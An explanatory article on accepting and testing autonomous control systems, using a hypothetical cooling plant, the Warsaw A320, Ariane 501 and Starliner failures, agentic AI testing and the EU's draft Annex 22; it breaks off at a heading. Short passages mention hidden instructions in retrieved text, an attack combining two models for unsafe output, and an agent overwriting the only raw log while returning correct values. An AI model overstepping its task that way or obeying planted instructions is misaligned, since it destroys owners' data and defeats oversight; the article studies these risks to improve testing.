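# Validating and accepting autonomous control systems before they are allowed to act on their own

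## What acceptance means for a system that acts on its own

An autonomous control system senses a situation, decides what to do and acts on a process without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless cars, insulin pumps that set their own dose, drones that pick their own route and software agents that repair a company's data. Before such a system runs unattended, someone has to decide that it is fit to do so, a decision engineers call acceptance. But the word covers several decisions, made by different people on different evidence. An organization that confuses them can end up running a system that nobody approved for the job it is doing.

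The decision chain is the series of steps from a sensor reading or other input to an action, where each step uses the output of the one before. Operational autonomy is the authority to act in real operation without prior human approval, within stated limits.

### An example: the cooling plant

A hypothetical controller cools a computer hall, setting the pumps and chillers every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Its decision chain has four steps: it discards implausible sensor readings, forecasts how much heat the computers will give off, plans which machines to run and how hard, and sends the commands. The hall is normally at 22 °C and must not pass 27 °C. A shift engineer supervises. She watches the plant and can take over, but she does not approve the settings.

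Without cooling, the hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute, so the 5 °C of margin lasts ten minutes. If the cooling stops just after a decision, the hall is at 24.5 °C by the next decision and 27 °C by the one after, so the controller has one useful chance to correct the problem. The engineer has the same ten minutes to notice the fault, work out what is wrong and act. Approving every plan by hand would take 96 approvals in an eight-hour shift, which is a fair reason to want autonomy.

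### Autonomy is an authority that someone grants

The definitions military testers use treat autonomy as authority given to a system, not as a trait that grows as the system gets better. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, traced autonomy to "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries" (quoted in C4ISRNET, *DoD releases autonomy study*, 2016). The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024), in its manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines an autonomous system by its "authority to make decisions." Under either definition, a person or an organization has to grant the authority and can withdraw it.

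The board also distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow prescriptive rules without deviation. This distinction is less helpful for acceptance, because a cooling controller built as a fixed table of rules would set the pumps with as little human approval as one that had learned from data, and a bad rule would heat the hall just as fast. The learned controller is harder to test, but both need someone's permission to run.

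Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the autonomy of an AI agent (software built on an AI model that takes actions with tools) is a design decision separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it works through calculations all day with nobody watching.

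Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same separation at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate what each system can do on one five-step scale (C1 to C5) and what the company allows it to do on another (A1 to A5). One system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 because it can plan and carry out a whole repair. The company runs it at A3, where a person monitors the work, approves consequential actions and can reverse them, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is rated C3, but the company limits it to advice (A2) because nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so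 the two cases show that a company can run systems this way, but not whether doing so prevents harm.

In this scheme, capability sets a ceiling on the permission but doesn't settle it. Feng and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, while Zheng and colleagues tie permission to the accountability that the deploying organization is prepared to take on. Zheng and colleagues' approach is better for acceptance, because if the controller is wrong, the owner of the computer hall loses the computers, while the supplier may lose only a customer.

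Permission also depends on what the actions affect. At A3, an agent may act without approval if its actions are reversible or if a safeguard limits the damage. Zheng and colleagues give control commands to a chemical process as an example of irreversible actions. The cooling plant falls between these cases, because an engineer can undo a bad pump setting in seconds but must do so within ten minutes to prevent heat damage.

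The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. It follows Feng and colleagues in calling for a separate measure of how much user involvement an agent requests. The owner of the hall can learn from a benchmark score that the controller forecasts heat well, but not whether it should run the hall at night.

### Verified, valid, accepted

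Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. Acceptance is the receiving party's decision to put the system into use. An acceptance test measures the system against agreed criteria, and the result decides whether it is accepted.

A system can pass verification and fail validation. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft slowed down partly by using ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing, and thrust reversers on the engines. An automatic interlock kept both from operating in the air. According to the Polish accident report, in the transcription hosted by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears each carried a load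 of at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed load on both shock absorbers.

The right landing gear touched the runway 770 meters from its start. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. Until then, the aircraft still counted as airborne under the interlock's conditions, even though its right gear was on the runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes after the first contact, but they did not work. The spoilers and reversers came on when the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes, which had a separate wheel-speed condition, came on about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

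So the interlock did what its conditions called for and would have passed a check against them. But those conditions did not reliably capture what the pilots needed, which was braking once the aircraft had landed. The interlock was not the only cause of the accident. The aircraft began its landing about 20 knots above the recommended speed, with a tailwind, and rolled out on a wet runway with three of its four main tires considerably worn. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* records that an earlier flight had reported windshear, and the flight manual instructed pilots to come in faster in that case. The accident happened even though both the crew and the interlock did what was specified.

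This aircraft had also held a certificate of airworthiness since April 1990 and had completed 6,721 flight cycles, each with a landing. A certificate and a long record of use are useful, but neither guarantees that conditions at the next landing will resemble those at earlier ones.

### Factory, site, operational and user acceptance tests

Industry splits acceptance into several tests because a buyer can learn different things at the supplier's factory and on its own premises. The LIMSWiki encyclopedia entry *Acceptance testing* and the software testers' syllabus text *Acceptance Testing* describe the usual division. The last column of the table shows what a pass usually permits, but the contract determines this for a given project.

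| Test | Who runs it | Where | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance test | The supplier's staff | The supplier's works | Delivery and installation |
| Site acceptance test | The buyer's staff or the users | The place of installation | Handover of the installed system |
| Operational acceptance test | Operations or system administration staff | The production environment or a simulation of it | Routine running and upkeep |
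| User acceptance test | The intended users, or an expert on their work | Real or simulated working conditions | The customer's sign-off that the system is fit for use |

For the cooling plant, the factory test would connect the controller to a simulated hall and compare its behavior with the contract. It would also include a completeness check of the delivery and a final inspection. The site test would connect the controller to the actual pipes and sensors, giving the first chance to discover, for example, that an electrician had swapped two temperature probes. In the operational test, the plant's own staff would restore the controller from a backup, recover it from a crash, check its security and confirm that the engineers had been trained. In the user test, shift engineers would work through a realistic night in which the heat load climbs and a chiller needs maintenance.

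These terms are used more loosely than the table suggests. LIMSWiki's entry classifies the factory test as user acceptance in one passage but assigns it to the supplier's employees in another. A contract that only requires "user acceptance" could therefore lead to a dispute.

The pass mark used in ordinary acceptance testing is a poor fit for autonomous systems. As LIMSWiki describes the process, a set of tests passes if the number of failed cases stays within a threshold agreed beforehand. If the owner and the supplier allow two failures in a hundred, a controller could pass while failing the only two cases in which a chiller trips. A person who checks each action may catch such a failure. When the system makes 288 decisions a day without human approval, the acceptance criteria (the measurable conditions it must meet) have to name the cases in which no failure is tolerable.

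*Acceptance Testing* lists building confidence among the main objectives of acceptance tests, notes that finding defects often isn't one, and treats a large number of defects at this stage as a risk to the project. That makes sense if earlier tests have already found the faults. But when a controller meets its full range of conditions for the first time on site, this approach gives everyone involved a reason not to look hard for faults.

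Even after the cooling controller passes all four tests, approving it to act alone is a separate decision with its own conditions. The owner could accept the controller, pay for it, and still use it for months only to recommend plans that the engineer enters by hand.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces also distinguish developmental testing from operational testing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, defines both in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a system's design and capabilities before initial production or deployment. The government alone carries out operational testing, before full-rate production or deployment, to judge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions.

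Govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users." A system that has worked well only for the engineers who built it hasn't met that standard. For major programs, Justia's *Sec. 4171* generally bars the contractor's employees from helping conduct the test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian appointed by the President, is independent of the officials who buy weapons and may have no responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice.

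According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a major program may not go past low-rate initial production until it has finished its initial operational test. The Director then reports to the Secretary of Defense and congressional committees on whether the testing was adequate and whether the tested items are effective and suitable. The report gives the people who decide an independent account of what they are about to buy. On that summary, a bad result does not by itself stop the program, so a military operational test differs from an industrial acceptance test, where the result determines whether the system is accepted.

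Developmental testing corresponds only roughly to verification, and operational testing only roughly to validation. The Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, includes among the purposes of that testing validating that a system can operate in its intended missions and assessing whether it is ready for the operational test. The two kinds of testing differ more clearly in who conducts the test and who uses the system during it.

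Autonomy makes this division harder to maintain. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, engineers at the British defense company QinetiQ, point out in a 2019 conference paper, *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, that a system that learns may change its behavior in response to a test, so repeating the test may give a different result. New versions may also come up for acceptance while users are still revising how they plan to use the system, which leaves no stable baseline to test against. The engineers add that operators' trust builds up through development, integration, training and deployment, which blurs the boundary between technical and operational assurance. They conclude that testing alone is unlikely to give satisfactory assurance. QinetiQ runs test ranges and sells test services, so it could benefit from the investment in such facilities that the paper argues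 for, but that interest doesn't remove the difficulty of testing learning systems. The DoD manual, as issued in December 2024, reflects part of this difficulty by excluding reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

One response is to bring developmental and operational testing closer together. GAO recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles, and Pentagon policy already encourages the two groups of testers to share data and planning. These changes still allow an independent judgment at the end, but recent orders could weaken that judgment. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the operational test office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff, and a November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight.

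### Two senses of "user acceptance"

"The users have accepted the system" can mean that someone with the authority to do so has reviewed the results of a user acceptance test and formally signed off. It can also mean that the people who are supposed to work with the system are willing to use it, which neither follows from a formal sign-off nor guarantees one. Information systems researchers study this attitude under the name "technology acceptance".

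Suppose the owner of the computer hall signs off the cooling controller after it passes all its tests. The night engineer has seen it shut down a chiller for reasons she couldn't understand, so she switches to manual control at the start of every shift. The controller has been formally accepted but hardly runs. If an emergency occurs, she will have less experience with it than the owner assumed in the acceptance paperwork.

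Now suppose the controller is still on trial, and its plans are supposed to be suggestions. After weeks of good plans, the engineers begin to enter them without reading them, and eventually one engineer writes a small script to enter them automatically. Everybody is now willing to use a system that nobody has accepted. This second case worries safety engineers more, because the controller now acts on the hall without limits that anyone has set. It can happen even with a system that isn't advanced. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk for people who work with agents at Level 1, near the bottom of a published scale of autonomy.

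Formal approval cannot make users willing to rely on a system, and their willingness is poor evidence that the system deserves approval. An owner should want users' willingness to match the system's actual performance, high where it does well and low where it does not. Parts of the DoD manual address this by requiring testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it. These abilities depend on a user's mental model, the working understanding of what the system does, why, and where it fails.

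### Operating domain and assurance case

Permission for a system to act autonomously has to come with stated conditions, called the operating domain, in which it applies. For the cooling plant, these might be a range of outdoor temperatures, a limit on the heat from the computers, a minimum number of working sensors and chillers, and no maintenance work on the pipes. The engineer runs the plant whenever any of these conditions is not met.

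The domain defines where the system is permitted to act, so it can differ from the range in which the system performs well, which the Defense Science Board calls its "envelope of competence." A careful owner keeps the domain inside that envelope, with some margin. The board also requires that people or machines be able to tell, once the system is deployed, whether it is operating reliably and within its envelope, so that someone can act if it is not. For example, a limit on outdoor temperature is useless if the plant has no outdoor thermometer. At Warsaw, a rule that the interlock was suitable only for landings in which both gears touch down almost together would have been accurate, but it would have done little to help a crew already on the runway.

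An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The claim is what the owner wants to rely on, the evidence consists of test results, analyses and operating records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. DoD's manual doesn't use the term, but it directs testers to do much the same thing by defining the operational space, collecting evidence and developing a rationale for the system's performance across that whole space.

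People tend to write down the claim and the evidence but not the argument connecting them. For example, the claim might be that the cooling controller keeps the hall at or below 27 °C throughout its operating domain, without help from the engineer. The evidence is a log from January to March in which the hall never exceeded 24 °C. Even if the log is accurate, it doesn't show that the controller can keep the hall cool enough in August, because the chillers release their heat to the outside air and have less capacity in hot weather. Anyone who tries to write the argument down will notice this gap when they try to get from "it worked in these months" to "it works throughout the domain." The owner can then either collect evidence in summer or restrict the domain to the outdoor temperatures in the log and leave the plant to the engineer on hotter days.

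## Why the whole decision chain must be tested, not only its parts

The winter log was poor evidence because it came from the wrong months, but evidence can also be poor because it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the supplier of the cooling controller provides separate test reports for the sensor filter, the forecast, the planner and the command link, all showing a pass. The owner wants to rely on a claim about the temperature of the hall, which none of these reports covers. An end-to-end test does cover it, because it runs the whole decision chain, from real or realistic inputs to the effects of the system's actions.

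### The argument, premise by premise

The case for requiring an end-to-end test has four premises:

1. Each step takes the output of the step before it as its input.
2. A component test uses inputs that the tester has assumed.
3. Errors can arise at the joins between steps, even when each step meets its own specification.
4. The system's actions change what it senses next.

If these hold, passing every component test does not establish that the chain works. But they are not equally secure.

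Each step in a decision chain feeds the next, though steps in real systems can have other inputs too. The cooling planner, for example, might also read the state of the pumps directly, which would let it reject a forecast that makes no sense. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the dependence between steps using the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from military theory. According to the guidebook, each part of the loop can be highly sensitive to inputs from the others, and delay, noise or miscalibration in one part can escalate through the rest.

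The premise about assumed inputs is the weakest, because a tester can record the forecast's output over a month and feed it to the planner, which removes much of the guesswork. But the recording goes out of date when the supplier changes the forecast, and it stays the same whatever the planner does. Many component tests don't even use recorded inputs. The guidebook lists overestimating the system as a risk of testing with ideal component inputs, which lack the noise and delay of actual hardware.

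Errors can also arise where two steps join. Suppose the forecast gives the average heat over the next hour, but the planner treats that figure as the peak. Both steps can pass their own tests because each tester interprets the figure the same way as the step being tested. The hall then gets too little cooling whenever the load comes in bursts. Careful interface documents prevent many such faults. The premise is only that they can happen, and the two space accidents described below show that they do, but two accidents are too few to show how often.

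Feedback matters for any system that acts repeatedly on the same process. The controller cools the hall, the probes then measure a cooler hall, and the controller bases its next plan on that reading. If the controller overcools and then undercools in growing swings, a tester who feeds it recorded temperatures, which don't respond to its actions, will not discover the problem. A system that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so there is one less reason to test it end to end.

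Component results would support a conclusion about the whole chain if engineers could prove that each step gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated range, and that each step's output always stays within the next step's range, including in conditions that the system's own actions create. But this depends on stating the ranges correctly, and every component test can look sound even when a range is wrong.

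### The arithmetic of a four-step chain

Suppose component tests show that each of the controller's four steps is right 99.5% of the time, and that faults in different steps are independent. The chain is right when all four steps are right, which happens 0.995⁴ ≈ 98.0% of the time. At 288 decisions a day, the chain makes about 5.7 faulty decisions, compared with about 1.4 faults a day for each step alone.

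Real faults are rarely independent, but for a plain chain this matters less than one might expect. If every fault came from one cause, such as a dip in the power supply, that upset all four steps at once, the chain would fail in only 0.5% of decisions, or 1.4 a day. If no two faults coincided, it would fail in 2.0%, or just under 5.8 a day. So as long as each step is still right 99.5% of the time when it runs inside the chain, the chain will fail between 1.4 and 5.8 times a day, and the estimate that assumes independence is already near the top of that range.

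Shared causes of failure matter far more for backups. Two independent copies of a step, each wrong 0.5% of the time, would both be wrong about once in 139 days. If the same conditions make both copies fail, they fail together 1.4 times a day, so the second copy adds no protection.

Shared causes also affect when faults occur. In the worst case, every faulty decision stops the cooling, and the hall's ten-minute margin covers one such decision but not two in a row. If faults are independent, two occur in a row about once every nine days. A stuck temperature probe could instead produce the day's 5.7 faults in a single run lasting nearly half an hour, which would overheat the hall even though the average fault rate is the same.

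Later steps can also correct errors from earlier ones. If the planner keeps enough spare cooling to absorb half the faults of the filter and the forecast, faulty decisions fall from 5.7 a day to about 4.3.

Feedback often helps, since a hall that is too warm shows up in the next reading and the controller can respond. But a faulty action can also push the hall into conditions that the component tests never covered. Suppose one faulty decision raises the chance that the next is also faulty from 2% to 20%. The daily total of faulty decisions would rise only from 5.7 to about 7.0, and an owner who looked only at that total would hardly notice the change. Back-to-back faults, however, would go from one every nine days to 1.4 a day, roughly twelve times as many.

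All these figures depend on the 99.5% being correct. A mix-up between average and peak heat would not show up in any of the four component results, yet it could make every decision wrong on a busy afternoon. The 5.7 is therefore a useful warning that good parts can make a mediocre chain, but not an estimate of how the chain will perform.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. It sent these measurements to the on-board computer, which steered by swiveling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

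Both units ran a routine whose only purpose was to align them before launch. On the earlier Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its designers kept it so that the software would be common to both rockets. Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a value in the routine grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format, which has a maximum of 32,767.

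The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the on-board computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The resulting air loads tore the rocket apart. Only the conversion error was a fault in the ordinary sense. The shutdown followed the specification, and the switch to a backup would have worked if the backup hadn't shared the flaw.

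The supplier of Ariane 5's inertial unit had tested it in harsher environmental conditions than the rocket required. At a simulation facility, engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, in which the computer's commands moved a simulated rocket and that movement determined the computer's next inputs. These simulations included many pieces of real equipment but used software models of both inertial units. Engineers there used the real unit only in open-loop tests, which checked its electrical connections and basic data traffic. Nobody had run the real unit through the countdown and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight.

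Engineers had originally planned to include Ariane 5's real inertial reference unit in the simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. They argued that the unit was already qualified on its own, that the facility could not generate precise enough test signals, that real hardware could not imitate failure modes, and that the unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond while the simulation worked in steps of 6. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered these arguments technically valid but thought the engineers had drawn the wrong conclusion. A system test is meant to check the whole system for its particular use, and some loss of precision would have been acceptable. With the real unit included, the simulations could have detected the failure. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight trajectory and reproduced the chain of events.

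The Board also found that testing the inertial unit alone, on a turntable with simulated Ariane 5 acceleration signals, would have exposed the fault. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the people testing the unit had no instruction to use it. The flight simulations did include the trajectory, because a flight can't be simulated without one. The strongest reason for testing end to end is that the rest of the chain supplies inputs missing from the component's specification.

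The test plan was also weak because each level of testing was supposed to check only what the previous level could not. This is efficient, but later tests might not catch something an earlier level missed. The remedies listed in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, include deliberate overlap between tests of the equipment, the rocket stage and the whole system.

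### Starliner's uncrewed test flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019, but failed to dock with the International Space Station as planned. In an update on the investigation by a joint NASA and Boeing review team, NASA describes two software errors and a loss of radio contact.

The first error was that Starliner copied the time from its Atlas V rocket before the final phase of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. SpaceNews reports that this put the capsule's timer off by 11 hours. After leaving the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines to enter a stable orbit, because its clock showed that the time to do so had long passed. Controllers commanded the burn from the ground, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station.

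Boeing's program manager, John Mulholland, told reporters in February 2020 that engineers had divided the mission into segments and tested the software on each one, partly because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours (Spaceflight Now, *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*). For the launch segment, according to Aerospace America, Boeing sent electronics loaded with the flight software to the rocket maker's facility in Denver. The joint simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. The wrong time did no harm until the capsule used it, and the engine burn was not due until about half an hour after lift-off. Mulholland said that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the problem.

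The second error concerned the service module, the propulsion section that the capsule drops before it re-enters the atmosphere. Its controller needed one map of thrusters and valves while the two were attached and another after they separated, but the interface documents listed only the first. With the wrong map, the module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing tested this part of the software with an emulator because the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings, and the emulator also lacked the correct map. The clock failure during the flight prompted engineers to search the rest of the software. They reran the separation sequence with the real controller, which was back in the laboratory, and sent a correction about three hours before landing, according to SpaceNews.

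A test can cover a mission from start to finish and still leave out part of the decision chain. A complete run from launch to docking would have exposed the clock error but not the missing map, which mattered only on the way home. Even a complete run of the return would have missed the map problem if it used the same faulty emulator. NASA therefore called for better end-to-end testing, with emulators similar enough to the flight system to uncover such problems. It traced the radio trouble to interference, which a laboratory run would probably also have missed unless someone had thought to simulate it.

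The review team made 80 recommendations, by NASA's count. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that 21 of them concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. The full list stayed confidential, according to New Atlas, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the team gave to testing compared with the organizational problems it also found at Boeing. Mulholland had an obvious interest in denying that his engineers had taken shortcuts, as he did, but his explanation of how the clock error escaped notice is consistent with how the error worked.

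### Why AI agents make the problem harder

The engineers of Ariane and Starliner could draw the whole chain before launch, but an AI agent puts part of its chain together as it works. It chooses which sources to search and which tools to call, saves notes to memory, and may delegate parts of the job to other agents, so two runs of the same request can take different steps.

A tester therefore has to judge the whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory, and not only the final answer. An agent asked to fill a gap in sensor data might overwrite the only copy of the raw log and still return the right values. Errors also become more likely over long trajectories. If an agent has a 99.5% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will get 50 steps in a row right only 78% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and undo their own mistakes, so this figure is open to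 the same doubts as the one for the cooling plant.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues collected 240 established testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examined what each practice assumes about the system under test. They identify eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

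| Assumption behind established tests | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behavior into classes and sample from each | Agents build new actions from their tools, so similar requests can lead to very different sequences |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources during a run, and a retrieved text may contain hidden instructions |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed before deployment | Tools and subagents can join after certification |
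| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step shapes the next, so small early differences spread |
| Test results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behavior while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities, and from outside a sensible change can look just like a misreading of the goal |
| Tested parts are a reliable guide to the assembled system | Agents pass each other free text, which the receiving agent has to interpret |
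| A human operator can supervise effectively | Speed, opacity and delegation leave the operator less time and a poorer understanding |

Component testing assumes that parts that work separately will also work together. Testers can check two conventional components against a written specification of the interface between them, but the interface between two agents is whatever text the first one produces. Richard and colleagues describe a military planning system in which separate subagents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each can return a plan that is sound on its own but assumes different troop positions and timetables from the others. The contradiction appears only when the coordinating agent combines the three plans, so no test of a single subagent can find it.

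In a multi-agent system, each agent that relays a mistake also makes it seem more credible. Research cited by Richard and colleagues suggests that whether the mistake grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the mistake itself. This is another reason not to estimate the system's reliability by multiplying the success rates of its parts.

The paper acknowledges that it mostly infers the strain on test methods from the properties of agents and reports no tests of its own. It also relies on public documents, so classified or informal practice may already fill some gaps. Its most striking figure comes from a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that two parts that each pass a safety test can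 form a whole that fails it, but we can infer little about ordinary operation from the 43% because the attacker chose the combination on purpose.

Testing the whole agent system also has limits. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, too small for a whole-system test to detect. The results are also hard to grade. Developers can ask a language model to judge a recorded trajectory, but in the first benchmark with expert annotations, no such judge did well on all types of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

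Testers may still be able to support narrower claims. For example, a checker can block certain commands when an agent tries to issue them, regardless of the earlier steps. An owner can test that checker far more thoroughly than the agent.

### Cost, coverage and finding the fault

End-to-end tests do take a lot of time and work, cover few cases and don't show where a fault lies, which are the usual objections to them. SciTechDaily reports that the teams' full rehearsal for Starliner's second test flight began 26 hours before the simulated launch and ran through docking, 32 hours of power-up procedures, and landing. A full day of testing in the real computer hall covers 288 decisions, while a year of logs provides 105,120 cases for testing the forecast on its own. If the hall gets too warm, you can't tell from the temperature which of the four steps went wrong.

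The objection applies only to replacing component tests with end-to-end tests, which hardly anyone proposes. The Department of Defense guidebook says that no single method can supply enough evidence and recommends building up from parts to the whole. Testers start with a single AI component, such as a target detector and its camera, go on to an assembly such as all the perception modules, and then test the complete vehicle. They run cheap tests in large batches first. These show where the system clearly succeeds or fails, so the team can save its expensive, realistic tests for the conditions in between. If a realistic test contradicts the batch results, the team looks for the flaw in its models, fixes it and repeats the earlier tests. The guidebook says savings on later repairs should greatly outweigh the cost, but gives no figures.

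If a team uses batch results to decide what to leave out of the realistic tests, mistakes in those results can't be caught by the tests it skips. The Ariane engineers left the inertial unit out of their simulations partly because it had already passed its own qualification. Some end-to-end runs should therefore cover conditions that the earlier tests marked as safe, starting with normal operation.

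The two space accidents also weaken the complaint about coverage. Ariane 501 was on its normal trajectory when its inertial units shut down, and Starliner's clock went wrong during a normal countdown. Neither fault needed a rare combination of circumstances, so one realistic run of the planned flight, with the right equipment connected, could have revealed it. This is often true of faults at the joins between components. If two components interpret a number differently, the error occurs every time they exchange it, so a handful of complete runs has a good chance of revealing it. Large batches of component tests and simulations remain essential for finding rare faults.

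To locate a fault, testers can record the output of every step during an end-to-end run, then repeat the component tests with the inputs that caused the failure. Starliner's engineers did something similar during its two-day flight, when they reran one segment with the real controller and found the missing map. For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest recording all exchanges with tools and models so that testers can replay a run, and planting known errors at the handoffs between agents to see which go undetected.

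For the cooling plant, the supplier could run the forecast on a year of logs to find the hours it handles worst, then connect it to the planner and try those hours in a simulated hall. Before the computers arrive, the owner could put electric heaters in the real hall and let the controller run the cooling for an ordinary day, then through the difficult hours, with a chiller switched off partway through one of them. If the hall warms faster than the simulation predicted, the supplier has to correct the simulation and repeat the earlier tests before anyone relies on them.

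## Turning intended behaviour into requirements that can be tested

Before anyone can run the heater test, the owner and the supplier have to agree on what counts as a pass. The owner wants the controller to "keep the hall cool", and nobody objects until the hall spends twenty minutes at 25.8 °C one afternoon. The supplier points out that no computer overheated, but the shift engineer says she would have started another chiller much sooner. They can't settle the disagreement by referring to the owner's request, because it sets no numerical limit.

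### From a wish to an acceptance criterion

Two people should be able to apply an acceptance criterion to the same test and reach the same verdict. This usually takes five parts:

| Part | For the cooling plant | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Outdoor air up to 30 °C, heat load up to the design limit, at least two working chillers | The supplier runs the test in January |
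| Measured quantity | The highest reading from any working probe, taken every ten seconds | An average over the hall hides a hot corner |
| Threshold | 27 °C, with a warning level of 25 °C | Nobody can say whether 25.8 °C is a failure |
| Time limit | Back to 25 °C or below within six minutes of passing it | The hall sits at 26.9 °C all night and passes |
| Required confidence | 95% confidence that a stated share of days will pass | One good day counts as proof |

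The wish can be written as two requirements. The temperature must never rise above 27 °C, and whenever it rises above 25 °C, it must return to 25 °C or below within six minutes.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

People tend to argue about the threshold, and the argument gets worse if they have it after seeing the results. *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, addresses this for AI models used in making medicines. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) consulted on it jointly. The annex covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that accepts or rejects products.

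Under the draft, an expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, and the company has to document and approve them before acceptance testing starts. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company needs to know how well its current process works. If the cooling plant's logs showed that under manual control the hall had never stayed above 25 °C for longer than six minutes, the six-minute limit would follow from that record. This rule sets only a minimum, so a model that replaces a badly run process could meet it and still perform badly.

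The draft also lets criteria differ between subgroups, such as sites or types of defect, and requires enough test data for every subgroup. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. But when reviewers compared sites over a few months, they found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high risk. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile" that seldom appeared at this site, which did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how reviewing outputs one at a time can miss an error that is visible only across many of them.

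Two of the draft's provisions would need tightening for a system that acts alone. The draft allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the final decision and the company monitors that person's performance. An owner who grants operational autonomy gives up this option. The draft also says that if a model misses its criteria, the company must document, investigate and "fully justify" the failure, which seems to leave room for accepting the model anyway. Justification can't be enough for failures that the owner of the hall has ruled out entirely.

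None of this is binding yet. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* ran from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected a final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026, meeting notes). According to Pharmaceutical Online, the text was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.

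The draft's scope may change too. It excludes models that keep learning during use and models that can give different outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, neither these nor generative AI should be used in critical applications. Industry groups want these limits relaxed. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views. The questions in its *Good manufacturing practice* announcement include what evidence would show that guardrails reliably contain such models, and whether some decisions are too critical for any guardrail to be enough.

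### Signal temporal logic

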